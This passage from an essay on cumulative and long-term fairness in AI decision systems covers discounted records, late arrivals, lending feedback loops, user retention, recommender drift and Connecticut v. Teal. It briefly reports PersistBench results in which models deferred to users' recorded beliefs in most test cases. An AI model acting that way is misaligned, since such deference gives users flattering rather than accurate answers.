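- **Full** stores everyone's totals, as FairQCM does, but learns only from real steps.
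- **Min** stores how far each customer is ahead of the one with the fewest.
- **Reset** stores the totals but returns them to zero whenever they are all equal.
- **RNN** is a recurrent neural network that learns its own summary of the past.

FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare of the five. The RNN beat some of the others and was quicker to learn not to waste doughnuts.

The second experiment adapts a lending model by Liu and colleagues. A bank makes one loan per step for 40 steps, choosing among four applicants in two groups. At the start, applicants in group A have a 50% chance of repaying and those in group B a 90% chance. Repaying raises an applicant's chance by 10 percentage points and defaulting lowers it by 10, within limits. The bank tries to keep the number of loans to each group equal at every step and to finish with a profit margin of at least 10%. All the methods reached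 the profit target, and FairQCM kept the groups closest to equal.

FairQCM also trained on larger batches of experience than Full did, 32 times larger in the doughnut experiment, which may explain part of its lead. Batch size can't explain all of the lead, because FairQCM also won in a smaller doughnut test that used lookup tables and no batches. Both environments were tiny, so the experiments provide little evidence about an assistant with thousands of users.

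### Ignore the past, count all of it, or let it fade

Someone still has to decide how much weight to give old outcomes. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) compares three options.

Ignoring the past is the simplest option. It requires no record, and nobody has to give anything up because of earlier decisions they didn't make. But small differences accumulate. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice and Bob get a cake and a doughnut to divide at every step, one item each. Both value the doughnut at 0.5, but Alice values the cake at 0.2 and Bob values it at 0.3. A rule that maximizes the worse-off person's value at each step always gives Alice the doughnut, so after 100 steps she has a total value of 50 and Bob has 30. If the rule included past steps, Alice would get the doughnut three times out of five, and both would end up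 with 38.

Counting everything equally makes it possible to correct such imbalances in full. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters. Three more courses need a teacher. The fairness score is 1 minus the gap between the lecturers divided by the total number of courses:

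| New courses for each lecturer | Score for this semester alone | Score with all past semesters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 / 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A planner who counts the past gives all three courses to the second lecturer and can make the totals equal a semester later, while a planner who ignores it splits the courses evenly every semester, so the gap stays at five courses.

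Making up for past inequality can greatly increase the total burden or slightly reduce it. In one of Torres and colleagues' tests, four vehicles had very unequal past mileage, and compensating for it doubled the total distance on the next trip, from 74 to 151. In another, with 40 workers and 40 tasks, the average burden on the four most burdened workers was 51 when the past counted and 87 under a rule that was fair only within each round. The total burden on all workers was also slightly lower when the past counted.

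The third option is to let old outcomes fade. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. That describes how people judge fairness but doesn't prove that they are right. Fading can make a problem seem to disappear. If a semester's courses count half as much with each semester that passes, and the lecturers split all new courses evenly, the fairness score reaches 0.99 after five semesters. Torres and colleagues describe this as compensating for past unfairness, but the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full recall is especially relevant in fields such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

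### People who arrive late

Full recall can overcompensate for past imbalances. In another of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob joins. If each step brings one item worth 1 to either of them, a rule with full recall gives Bob the next ten items. Kumar and Yeoh suggest this could be unfair to Alice, since she made her early gains before Bob joined.

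Their alternative updates each person's record as follows:

new record = γ × old record + value received now

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule ignores the past, and at 1 it has full recall. With γ = 0.8, and each item going wherever it leaves the lower record as high as possible, the steps around Bob's arrival are:

| Step | Who gets the item | Alice's record | Bob's record |
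|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice | 4.46 | 0 |
| 11 | Bob | 3.57 | 1.00 |
| 12 | Bob | 2.86 | 1.80 |
| 13 | Bob | 2.29 | 2.44 |
| 14 | Alice | 2.83 | 1.95 |

Bob gets three items in a row, and after that they take turns. With γ = 0.9 he would get five in a row.

This is a compromise, but it treats someone who was absent the same as someone who was neglected. If Bob had been there from the start and received nothing for ten steps, his record would also be 0 and he would get the same three items.

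Fairness can be counted from the time a person arrives. In *Online cake cutting*, Walsh (2011) considers colleagues who come to share a birthday cake at different times, some of whom leave before others arrive. No procedure can guarantee everyone a proportional share of the whole cake, because the last person may want only a slice that somebody has already taken. Walsh proposes standards that start when a person arrives. Under weak proportionality, if three people are still to be served and a newcomer values the remaining cake at 60% of the whole, the newcomer is entitled to a piece they value at 20%. Weak envy-freeness leaves out what others received before the newcomer came, and immediate envy-freeness also leaves out what they receive after the newcomer leaves.

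By this standard, Alice and Bob would take turns from step 11. If Bob had been present but ignored, he would still have a claim to ten items.

How a system treats newcomers also affects whether users can cheat. Under full recall, a new account starts at zero and goes to the front of the queue, so users could gain by opening one. If newcomers start level with everyone else, only users who are already ahead have a reason to do this.

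### Why a fading record stays small

If no single outcome is worth more than 1, a fading record can never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With full recall, the limit rises by 1 at every step. Kumar and Yeoh's main objection to full recall is that this growth makes fair rules hard to learn over long horizons. They also calculate a half-life, the number of steps after which an outcome counts half as much:

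| γ | Half-life in steps | Upper limit of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system stores records for ten people in intervals of width 1. After 10,000 steps with full recall, it has to allow for 10,000¹⁰ (10⁴⁰) combinations. With γ = 0.99, there are 100¹⁰ (10²⁰). That is still far too many to list, but the number doesn't grow with the horizon.

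A fading record is still not value-regular, because it can take infinitely many values below its limit. A finite memory can only approximate it, but the rounding errors fade along with the older entries. If each update is off by at most 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the record is never off by more than 0.1.

Kumar and Yeoh tested whether fading the past helps a system learn. At each step, a central allocator gave two items to two of ten people. Two of the ten always valued items highly, at 0.8 to 1, while the others' values ranged from 0 to 1. The allocator trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. They ran each setting ten times and judged the results by everyone's true totals, without any fading.

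An allocator with no memory consistently favoured the two advantaged people. An allocator with full recall did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the one with no memory. Allocators with fading records learned to be fair even in the longest episodes, although the best γ depended on the goal. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but helping the worst-off person required 0.99.

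So a system may reach a fairer total by forgetting part of the past while it learns. But the experiment doesn't show that full recall can't work. Training lasted a million steps, which is only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh note that the weaker methods sometimes seemed to be catching up when it ended. They also didn't test a memory like Alamdari and colleagues' Min, which stores only the gaps between people. Those gaps stay small as long as the allocation is fair. A hand-written rule that favours whoever has the lowest total needs no training.

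### A fading record in everyday use

Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, already works this way. According to its documentation, SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, accounts that have used less than their share get priority, and past usage has a default half-life of seven days. With that default, computing time from four weeks ago counts for a sixteenth of its original amount. The formula that Schoenfelder (2021) quotes in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?* has the same form as Kumar and Yeoh's update.

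Administrators can also turn fading off and reset all records to zero at intervals from a day to a year, which replaces a cumulative standard with a per-round one. SchedMD advises against this in most cases because a cluster with hard usage limits could end up with nothing to run.

The half-life is a matter of judgement. Bennett (2020), writing as an administrator in *Multifactor priority configuration*, says a longer half-life makes priorities "fairer" and suggests relating it to the longest job the cluster allows. The equivalent for an assistant might be how long an answer stays useful. Writing in a user's preferred style benefits them for minutes, but recommending a university may matter for years.

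### Who keeps an assistant's record?

In a group chat, the assistant can use the shared history as a record of whose wishes have prevailed. When users have separate conversations, only the operator can compare how they have fared. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench* that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep notes on each user and typically insert them into that user's later conversations. The assistant can learn from these notes that a user is vegetarian, but not whether other users' wishes have prevailed more often.

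These notes are already sensitive. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked, 28% contained personal data as defined by EU law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. A fairness record could be much less revealing. It might store no topics or text, only one number per user showing how often the answers have suited them.

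It is probably best to keep that number out of the model's prompt and let ordinary software use it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases designed to provoke misuse of stored notes, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts failed. The median model let irrelevant notes distort its answers in 53% of cases and deferred to the user's recorded beliefs in 97%. Strict filtering of the notes reduced the average rate of distortion from 50% to 0% and the average rate of deference from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to make full use of helpful notes in 97% of cases, up from 20%.

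Privacy controls can leave gaps in a fairness record. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's temporary chats neither use nor create memories by default, although OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days. If the record left out these chats, people who used them often would seem underserved and gain priority. By contrast, locking a chat with a PIN hides it from the user's history but doesn't change how OpenAI stores it, according to Tronco's *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026).

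*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what an assistant remembers about them. That is reasonable for personal notes, but a fairness record also affects other people's claims. A user who could delete their past wins would move ahead of everyone else. To prevent this, an operator could allow deletion but then treat the user as a newcomer who starts level with the others.

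### Can groups be compared without sensitive data?

Comparing groups seems to require knowing who belongs to them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that privacy rules and other laws often make that information unavailable. For groups based on taste, the operator can use votes or ratings instead, and standards such as proportional justified representation don't require anyone to name the groups. Groups based on race or ethnicity are harder to compare without membership information.

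*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this that LinkedIn has in operation. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. For the rest, the system uses surname and location to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group. A member with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average and is never assigned to a category. One team holds these estimates and another holds the outcomes, such as how a ranking treated each member. The teams combine the two in encrypted form, decrypt only the group statistics and delete the data on individuals.

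An operator could save the group statistics each month and add them up over a year. But because the system deletes the individual data, those statistics would not show whether the same members of a group lost out every month. The operator also could not use them to decide whom to favour next, since that would require linking each user to a group. The method therefore suits audits better than rules that compensate people while the system is running. The estimates can also be wrong, and *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that inferring sensitive traits from other data often introduces bias and legal problems.

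### When people change groups or change their minds

Suppose 12 users have had six shared answers: three concise, two detailed and one cautious. Two of the six users who prefer concise answers then switch to preferring detailed ones. If the system keeps a record for each group, these two users are now counted as having had two suitable answers, even though three suited them at the time. If it keeps a record for each person, they are still counted as having had three, and the other four members of the detailed group as having had two. The second method seems fairer, because it counts the answers that suited each person when they got them. It also works for someone who belongs to several groups at once.

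An operator can keep a personal record of this kind without storing old preferences, by noting whether each answer suited the user when they received it and then discarding the preference. Recording this at the time matters because assistants revise what they know about people. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now updates its memories as time passes. If an operator recalculated the whole record from each user's latest preferences, the two users above would drop from three suitable answers to two, even though the answers they had received were the same.

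## What happens when decisions change the people they affect?

Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit score and defaulting damages it, so two groups can receive equal numbers of loans and end up further apart. A running total doesn't capture this because it counts every decision as worth a fixed amount to whoever receives it. An assistant's answers can also change people, by shaping what they want or by driving them away.

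### When does lending help a group?

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* how a bank's lending rule would change the average credit score of a disadvantaged group. Several later studies adapted their model, including the lending experiment in which Alamdari and colleagues compared kinds of memory.

A borrower's expected change in score is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x)),

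where *x* is the current score, ρ(x) is the chance of repayment at that score, c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. The change in the group's mean score is

Δμ = the sum over all scores *x* of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x).

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score *x*, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. People without a loan keep their old score. A lending rule brings improvement if Δμ is positive, stagnation if it is zero and decline if it is negative.

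In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 2/3. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only when that chance is above 4/5. Because the bank's cutoff is stricter, a profit-maximising bank never lowers the group's mean score in this model.

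Suppose group A has 100 people in five bands of 20, with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay and earns one unit on each repaid loan.

| Share of group A with a loan | Change in A's mean score | Bank's profit from A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | +12.0 | 0 |
| 60% | +9.0 | −20 |
| 80% | −3.0 | −60 |
| 100% | −19.5 | −110 |

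Liu and colleagues plot the change in score against the lending rate and call the result the outcome curve. It bends downwards because each further borrower is less likely to repay than the one before. Here it peaks at 40% and falls to zero at 75%. A bank that maximises profit stops at 20%, so a fairness rule that increases lending could help, but it could also increase lending too much.

Liu and colleagues studied two such rules. Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Under equal opportunity, it must lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The bank still earns as much as it can within the rule.

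Now add a group B, in which 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 75% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 80% of B and 20% of A. With one, the result for A depends on how large B is:

| Size of group B | Demographic parity: A's lending rate and score change | Equal opportunity: A's lending rate and score change |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
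| 300 | 60%, +9.0 | 60%, +9.0 |
| 900 | 80%, −3.0 | 70%, +3.0 |

The larger B is, the more the bank would lose by lending to fewer people in B, so it meets demographic parity by lending to more people in A. With 900 people in B, this makes A worse off on average than if nobody in A had received a loan. Under equal opportunity, the bank makes fewer loans to A. Lending to 80% of B reaches 83% of the people in B who would repay, and the bank can reach the same share of those who would repay in A by lending to 70% of A.

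Neither rule is better in general. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, and others where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, A. If a fifth of A's members will almost certainly repay and the rest almost certainly won't, a profit-seeking bank already lends to nearly all of A's reliable borrowers. If it lends to a smaller share of B's reliable borrowers, equalising the two shares may mean rejecting some of A's.

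Liu and colleagues ran a simulation using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black and white borrowers as the two groups. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three rules lowered the average. The initial scores were real, but the researchers chose how much a borrower's score would rise after repayment or fall after default.

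They also point out that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends too little to begin with. If the bank can predict outcomes well, it can instead directly maximise the group's score improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, giving up 10 units of profit would be enough to reach the peak of the curve.

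### Losing the users a system serves badly

Decisions can also change who is there for the next decision. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled services such as speech recognisers, which often make more errors on minority accents. If λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, then

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

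Rₖ is the group's average loss (its error rate, for example), ν is the share of users who keep using the system at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise average loss over the current users. A shrinking group therefore counts for less in training and gets worse service, so more of its members leave.

The process can start from perfect fairness. Suppose one group wants a setting at −1 and another group of equal size wants it at +1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want, and a share e^(−loss) of users stays each round. Average loss is lowest when the setting is 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting moves towards what it wants, so its lead grows by about 10%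 a round. Eventually the setting is close to what the larger group wants, and only about 2% of the other group's members stay from one round to the next.

If loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best setting jumps all the way to the larger group's preference as soon as that group has one more member than the other. No retention function can make the balance stable then. An assistant that always uses the most popular style behaves the same way.

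Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used almost the same equation to study fairness rules:

Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) × πₖ(t) + βₖ,

where Nₖ is the size of group *k*, πₖ is the probability that a member stays and βₖ is the number of arrivals. They assume that when a group's share grows, the decisions suit it better and the other group worse. They then prove that, from a natural starting point, a group's share keeps moving in whichever direction it first moves.

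Common fairness rules may not stop one group from becoming much smaller than another, because they may equalise something other than what makes people stay. Suppose a service approves the same share of both groups, but each month it makes mistakes about 10% of one and 30% of the other, and everyone it makes a mistake about leaves. If 100 people join each group every month, the groups settle at 100/0.1 = 1,000 and 100/0.3 ≈ 333 members, so one ends up three times as large. If the operator also retrains on its current users, the gap grows further. Equalising error rates would prevent the gap. But if people leave when the service rejects them, as loan applicants might, equal approval rates would be the better rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the rule only after modelling why people leave.

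### Limiting the loss of the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the researchers use distributionally robust optimisation. This method minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the training data that stays within a fixed distance of the original. In practice, it gives more weight to examples with high loss.

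The permitted distance depends on the smallest group the developer wants to protect. If that group makes up a share α of the users, the distance, measured by chi-squared divergence, is (1/α − 1)², or 16 for a group of 20%. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the loss of any group of that size or larger, so keeping it low protects all of them. Controlling loss in every round also stops the groups from shrinking away, as long as lower loss makes more people stay.

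The guarantee is tightest when losses differ mainly between groups. If they differ mostly within groups, the method gives extra weight to hard cases in every group and helps the minority less. It also lowers average quality, because the developer is no longer minimising the average loss.

### Equal approval and unequal wealth

Liu and colleagues followed people for a single round, and later rounds can turn out differently. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that a one-step analysis fails to predict long-run behaviour, even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. In the 2020 study, a lender that followed equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group over time, while a lender that maximised profit did not.

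Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator, Eutopia, in which people also change how often they apply. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting differences based on US income data. Each person has a level of wealth, a loan size and a chance of default. A lender sees a batch of applicants and approves or refuses each one. A repaid loan earns the lender interest and makes the borrower wealthier. A default costs the lender the whole loan and leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

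Each group then applies at the rate

λ(t) = f(mean wealth) + 0.3 × the sum over past approvals of e^(−2 × time since approval).

The function *f* rises with the group's wealth relative to the population, so wealthier groups apply more. Recent approvals also encourage applications. The constants are the same for men and women, so any difference that develops comes from their starting wealth and the lender's decisions.

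The lender learns by trial and error to maximise profit plus a weighted fairness term. This term is based either on decisions, using each group's approval rate among people who would repay (as equal opportunity does), or on outcomes, using each group's mean wealth. For each measure, Palit and colleagues tried three goals: a small gap between the groups, a high value for the worse-off group and a high total.

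They trained each lender for 1,000 episodes of 200 decisions, then deployed it for another 3,000 episodes. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learning method that takes the applicants' reactions into account, with standard deviations for the wealth gap. The last column shows how much men's wealth grew for each unit of growth in women's.

| Fairness term | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's growth / women's growth |
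|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Approval rates: small gap | 7.44 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
| Approval rates: help the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 |
| Approval rates: high total | 6.76 | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 |
| Wealth: small gap | 4.91 | 47 ± 82 | 1.05 |
| Wealth: help the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 |
| Wealth: high total | 4.72 | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 |

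The lender that aimed for equal approval rates achieved them early. Its fairness term then had no effect, and it behaved almost like a lender that optimized only for profit. Men started out wealthier and applied more often, and in the end they made four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person as women. Equal approval rates could not help women who had not applied.

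Under the three decision-based objectives, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. Women also gradually stopped applying. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked at about 5% to 7%, then fell to between 1.8% and 5%, depending on the objective, while the share of men rose to between 9% and 12%.

Penalising the wealth gap nearly closed it, and the lender still earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Almost everyone received a loan at some point. The penalty remained effective because men's greater wealth and higher application rate kept widening the gap, so the lender had to keep correcting it.

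But measuring outcomes was not enough by itself. The other two wealth objectives left much larger gaps than their decision-based versions, because women's wealth grew at least seven times as fast as men's. The result for helping the group with the lower approval rate also looks better than it is. The average gap over ten runs was 208, with a reported standard deviation of 1,329. If the same group had been ahead in every run, the standard deviation could not have been above about 660. Men must therefore have been ahead in some runs and women in others, so the gaps partly cancelled in the average.

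An ordinary learning method that did not account for applicants' reactions ended up approving nearly everyone under six of the seven objectives. Approving everyone satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity on every decision. Men's wealth still grew about ten times as fast as women's, because men applied more.

Some of this depends on how the simulator works. In it, a default never makes a borrower poorer, so lending widely cannot cause the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues found. People's chances of default also stay fixed as they become wealthier. Palit and colleagues present Eutopia as a way to compare methods, not as a general recipe.

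### Requiring fairness now and later

A fairness measure that covers a longer period must still specify whether it counts decisions or outcomes. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describe several definitions that add up group differences over time. One is return parity, a form of cumulative fairness that limits the difference between two groups' expected total rewards over the whole process. The reward could be either an approval or a gain in wealth, and Eutopia shows that these can differ greatly.

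A lender could also impose separate requirements on each decision and on the long-term result. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, do this with a causal model. Their short-term requirement limits the effect of a protected trait, such as sex, on each decision, directly or through features the lender has no good reason to use. Their long-term requirement limits the trait's effect on a decision at a chosen later time, through the features that earlier decisions have shaped. The lender minimises its total loss subject to both requirements.

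Fairness over time can conflict with fairness per decision. Correcting past discrimination may require treating groups differently now, which the per-decision requirement restricts. Dropping that requirement may not be an option, because laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act apply to individual lending decisions. But per-decision fairness alone does not correct differences that earlier decisions created. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, Hu and Zhang's method maintained long-term fairness over several steps, whereas fairness deteriorated under ordinary one-shot rules.

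### Can a fairer rule also be better for the lender?

In Eutopia, closing the wealth gap cost the lender a third of its profit. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* when a fairer rule would also benefit the lender, once people have changed in response to it.

Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If that applicant repays and their chance rises to 90%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Approving them therefore brings an average later gain of 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, while refusing them brings none because a refusal doesn't make them more creditworthy. The bank should be willing to approve applicants slightly below its break-even point, which also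 gives the disadvantaged group more loans.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a bank that chooses from a range of rules that weight fairness differently. If approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves them cheaper for the bank to serve than refusing them would, then ignoring fairness is never the best choice after the first round. Some fairer rule is at least as good for both sides and better for one.

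They tested this on credit scores from the same US data that Liu and colleagues used. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. A bank that ignored fairness required a score of about 655 from Black applicants. When repaying added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, the bank could lower this requirement to about 620, 580 or 550 and leave neither side worse off afterwards. The bank's goal here was to reduce the rejection rate of the worse-off group. When the goal was instead to make the groups' rejection rates equal, the bank also became stricter with white applicants, who were 88% of the sample. In that case, its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

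The comparison covers only the population that returns after one round of lending. It leaves out what the bank loses on the first loans, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work.

They also show that a lender can do better because its borrowers are harmed. In one test, repayment never raised a borrower's score and default lowered it by 150. As the bank lent more freely to Black applicants, their creditworthiness fell but its decisions became more accurate, because people who had defaulted were now easy to classify as bad risks. The measure counted this as an improvement, but a bank that counted only its profits and losses on loans saw no gain. Klassen and colleagues have a similar worry about an assistant that makes people more alike, since in both cases a system scores better by making people easier for it to handle.

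### Recommenders that change tastes and lose creators

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a recommender as a system that has to steer users and creators who react to it. In the paper's first example, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, a user in the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and a user in the second has a 50% chance. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join the two groups in proportion to their current sizes.

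In this model, unlike those of Hashimoto and Zhang, a shrinking group also attracts fewer newcomers. On average, the first group's share falls from almost half to about 11% after 20 rounds. A small difference in how well the content suits each group is enough to cause this, even if nobody treats the groups unfairly at the start.

Recommendations can also change what people want. In another example, a user's interest in a topic is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and each recommendation *r* moves it:

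new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r.

If the platform shows a user more of the topic (*r* = 1) whenever *x* is above 0.5 and none of it (*r* = 0) otherwise, users move towards the extremes. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. An evaluator who compared each recommendation with the user's current interest would see the match improve every time, even though the platform had created most of the difference between the two users. Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random ones reduces the drift but also lowers engagement.

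Creators can leave too. De Pasquale and colleagues consider three creators and three groups of users, with 100, 100 and 10 members. The first creator has a value of 0.9 for each user in the two large groups. The second has a value of 0.9 for each user in the small group and 0.4 for each user in the second large group. The third suits almost nobody. Creators tend to leave if they reach fewer than about 10% of users.

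If everyone sees the creator they like best, the second creator reaches only the ten users in the small group, or 4.8% of the total, and almost certainly leaves. The small group's best remaining option is then worth 0.2. The platform can keep the second creator, with a probability of about 92%, by also showing them to 16 users in the second large group:

| What happens | Value per user in the large groups | Value per user in the small group | Total value |
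|---|---|---|---|
| The second creator leaves | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.20 | 182 |
| The platform keeps the second creator | 0.90 and 0.82 | 0.90 | 181 |

The total hardly changes, but the small group is much better off. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness over time can improve a platform's overall performance, but in this example, keeping the creator mainly moves value from a large group to a small one. The case for keeping the creator therefore depends on how much weight the platform gives the worst-off users.

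A rule that guarantees every creator some exposure would force the platform to promote the third creator, while a rule that guarantees exposure in proportion to how much users value a creator's work would keep the second creator without promoting the third. But if the third creator were the only source of some viewpoint, a platform concerned about polarisation might have a reason to keep them as well.

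### Could an assistant lose its minorities?

To see what these loops might mean for an assistant, suppose a developer has to choose the style of each answer for everyone at once. Every month, 300 people join who prefer concise answers, 200 who prefer detailed ones and 100 who prefer cautious ones, the same proportions as in the 12-prompt example. A user stays for another month with a probability of 50% if none of the answers suit them, rising steadily to 90% if all of them do. The equation from Zhang and colleagues then gives the long-run mix of users:

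| How the developer divides the answers | Concise users | Detailed users | Cautious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular style | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| In proportion to current users | 62% | 26% | 11% |
| In proportion to newcomers | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| Equally between the styles | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The second rule is exactly proportional every month, but it reduces the share of cautious users by about a third. They see fewer answers that suit them, so more of them leave, and the rule then gives the smaller group fewer answers. Setting the developer's targets in proportion to newcomers weakens this effect because the targets no longer shrink with the group. An equal split removes the effect, which is a reason to favor equality between groups that applies only when their membership can change.

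The size of the effect depends on how much answer style affects whether people stay. If retention ranged only from 50% to 60%, even the first rule would leave a mix of 56%, 30% and 15%, close to the mix of newcomers. People may also keep using an assistant that suits them poorly, either because their employer chose it or because the alternatives are no better. In that case, a steady user base would not show that the assistant was serving everyone well.

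The loop continues through training only if people who leave also lose their influence on the training data, which depends on where the data comes from. If a developer trains on the ratings or conversations of current users, a group that leaves will count for less in the next version. Recruiting annotators to match a chosen population breaks the loop, although the annotators may still not represent the users. A developer could also give more weight to feedback from groups that have shrunk, but would first have to identify them.

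Retraining can create a feedback loop that affects all users at once. Assistants that keep notes about their users could create a smaller loop for each person without retraining. If an assistant records that someone prefers short answers, it will give that person more of them, and the person may get used to them or have fewer chances to ask for anything else. The opinion model of De Pasquale and colleagues describes a process like this, but it is a simplified simulation of a recommender and does not measure how people respond to an assistant.

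Very little of the evidence for these loops comes from people using a real system. Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed how loans would change those scores, and the other results on lending and recommendation come from theory or simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues write that feedback loops have been observed in policing and credit markets. However, Liu and colleagues describe Fuster and colleagues' work on credit markets as a static model without feedback, and Ensign and colleagues' work on policing as a theoretical analysis.

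The main exception is a test in which Hashimoto and colleagues had crowdworkers use a text autocomplete system. Training the system to protect the worst-served users made minority users more satisfied on average, and the gap between groups grew less. This supports the link between training and satisfaction, though for a much simpler tool than a current assistant. The test doesn't show how many people would abandon an assistant that suited others better, or whether their absence would make its next version worse for people like them.

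Palit and colleagues explain why such evidence is hard to get for lending. Historical records usually come from a single lending rule, so they don't show how people would respond to another, and testing a rule that might harm a protected group would be unethical and possibly illegal. Varying answer style carries much less risk. A developer could give randomly chosen communities different mixtures of concise, detailed and cautious answers for a few months, then compare how many people from each group stayed and how much feedback they gave. The trial would have to randomise whole communities, such as workplaces that share one assistant, because the loop depends on how a group's size affects the answers everyone in the community receives.

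## When is an equal total not enough?

Cumulative fairness lets later decisions make up for earlier ones. This works best when the people who lost out earlier are the ones who gain later, and when their gains are worth about as much as their losses.

### Can a favour to one person repay another?

If a system keeps one total for each group, the total can balance even though the members who lost out get nothing back. Suppose the chatbot that names universities unfairly leaves out one small college all year, then names a different one twice as often as it should to even out the total for small colleges. The total is now right, but the first college has gained nothing.

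The state of Connecticut relied on a total of this kind in court. In 1978 it gave a written exam to 329 people who wanted permanent posts as supervisors in its welfare department. Anyone who failed was out of the running, including four black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years. They sued. About a month before the trial, the state chose 46 people for promotion from among those who had passed:

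| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a promotion exam had put black candidates at a disadvantage, but a larger share of black candidates than white candidates was eventually promoted. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four.

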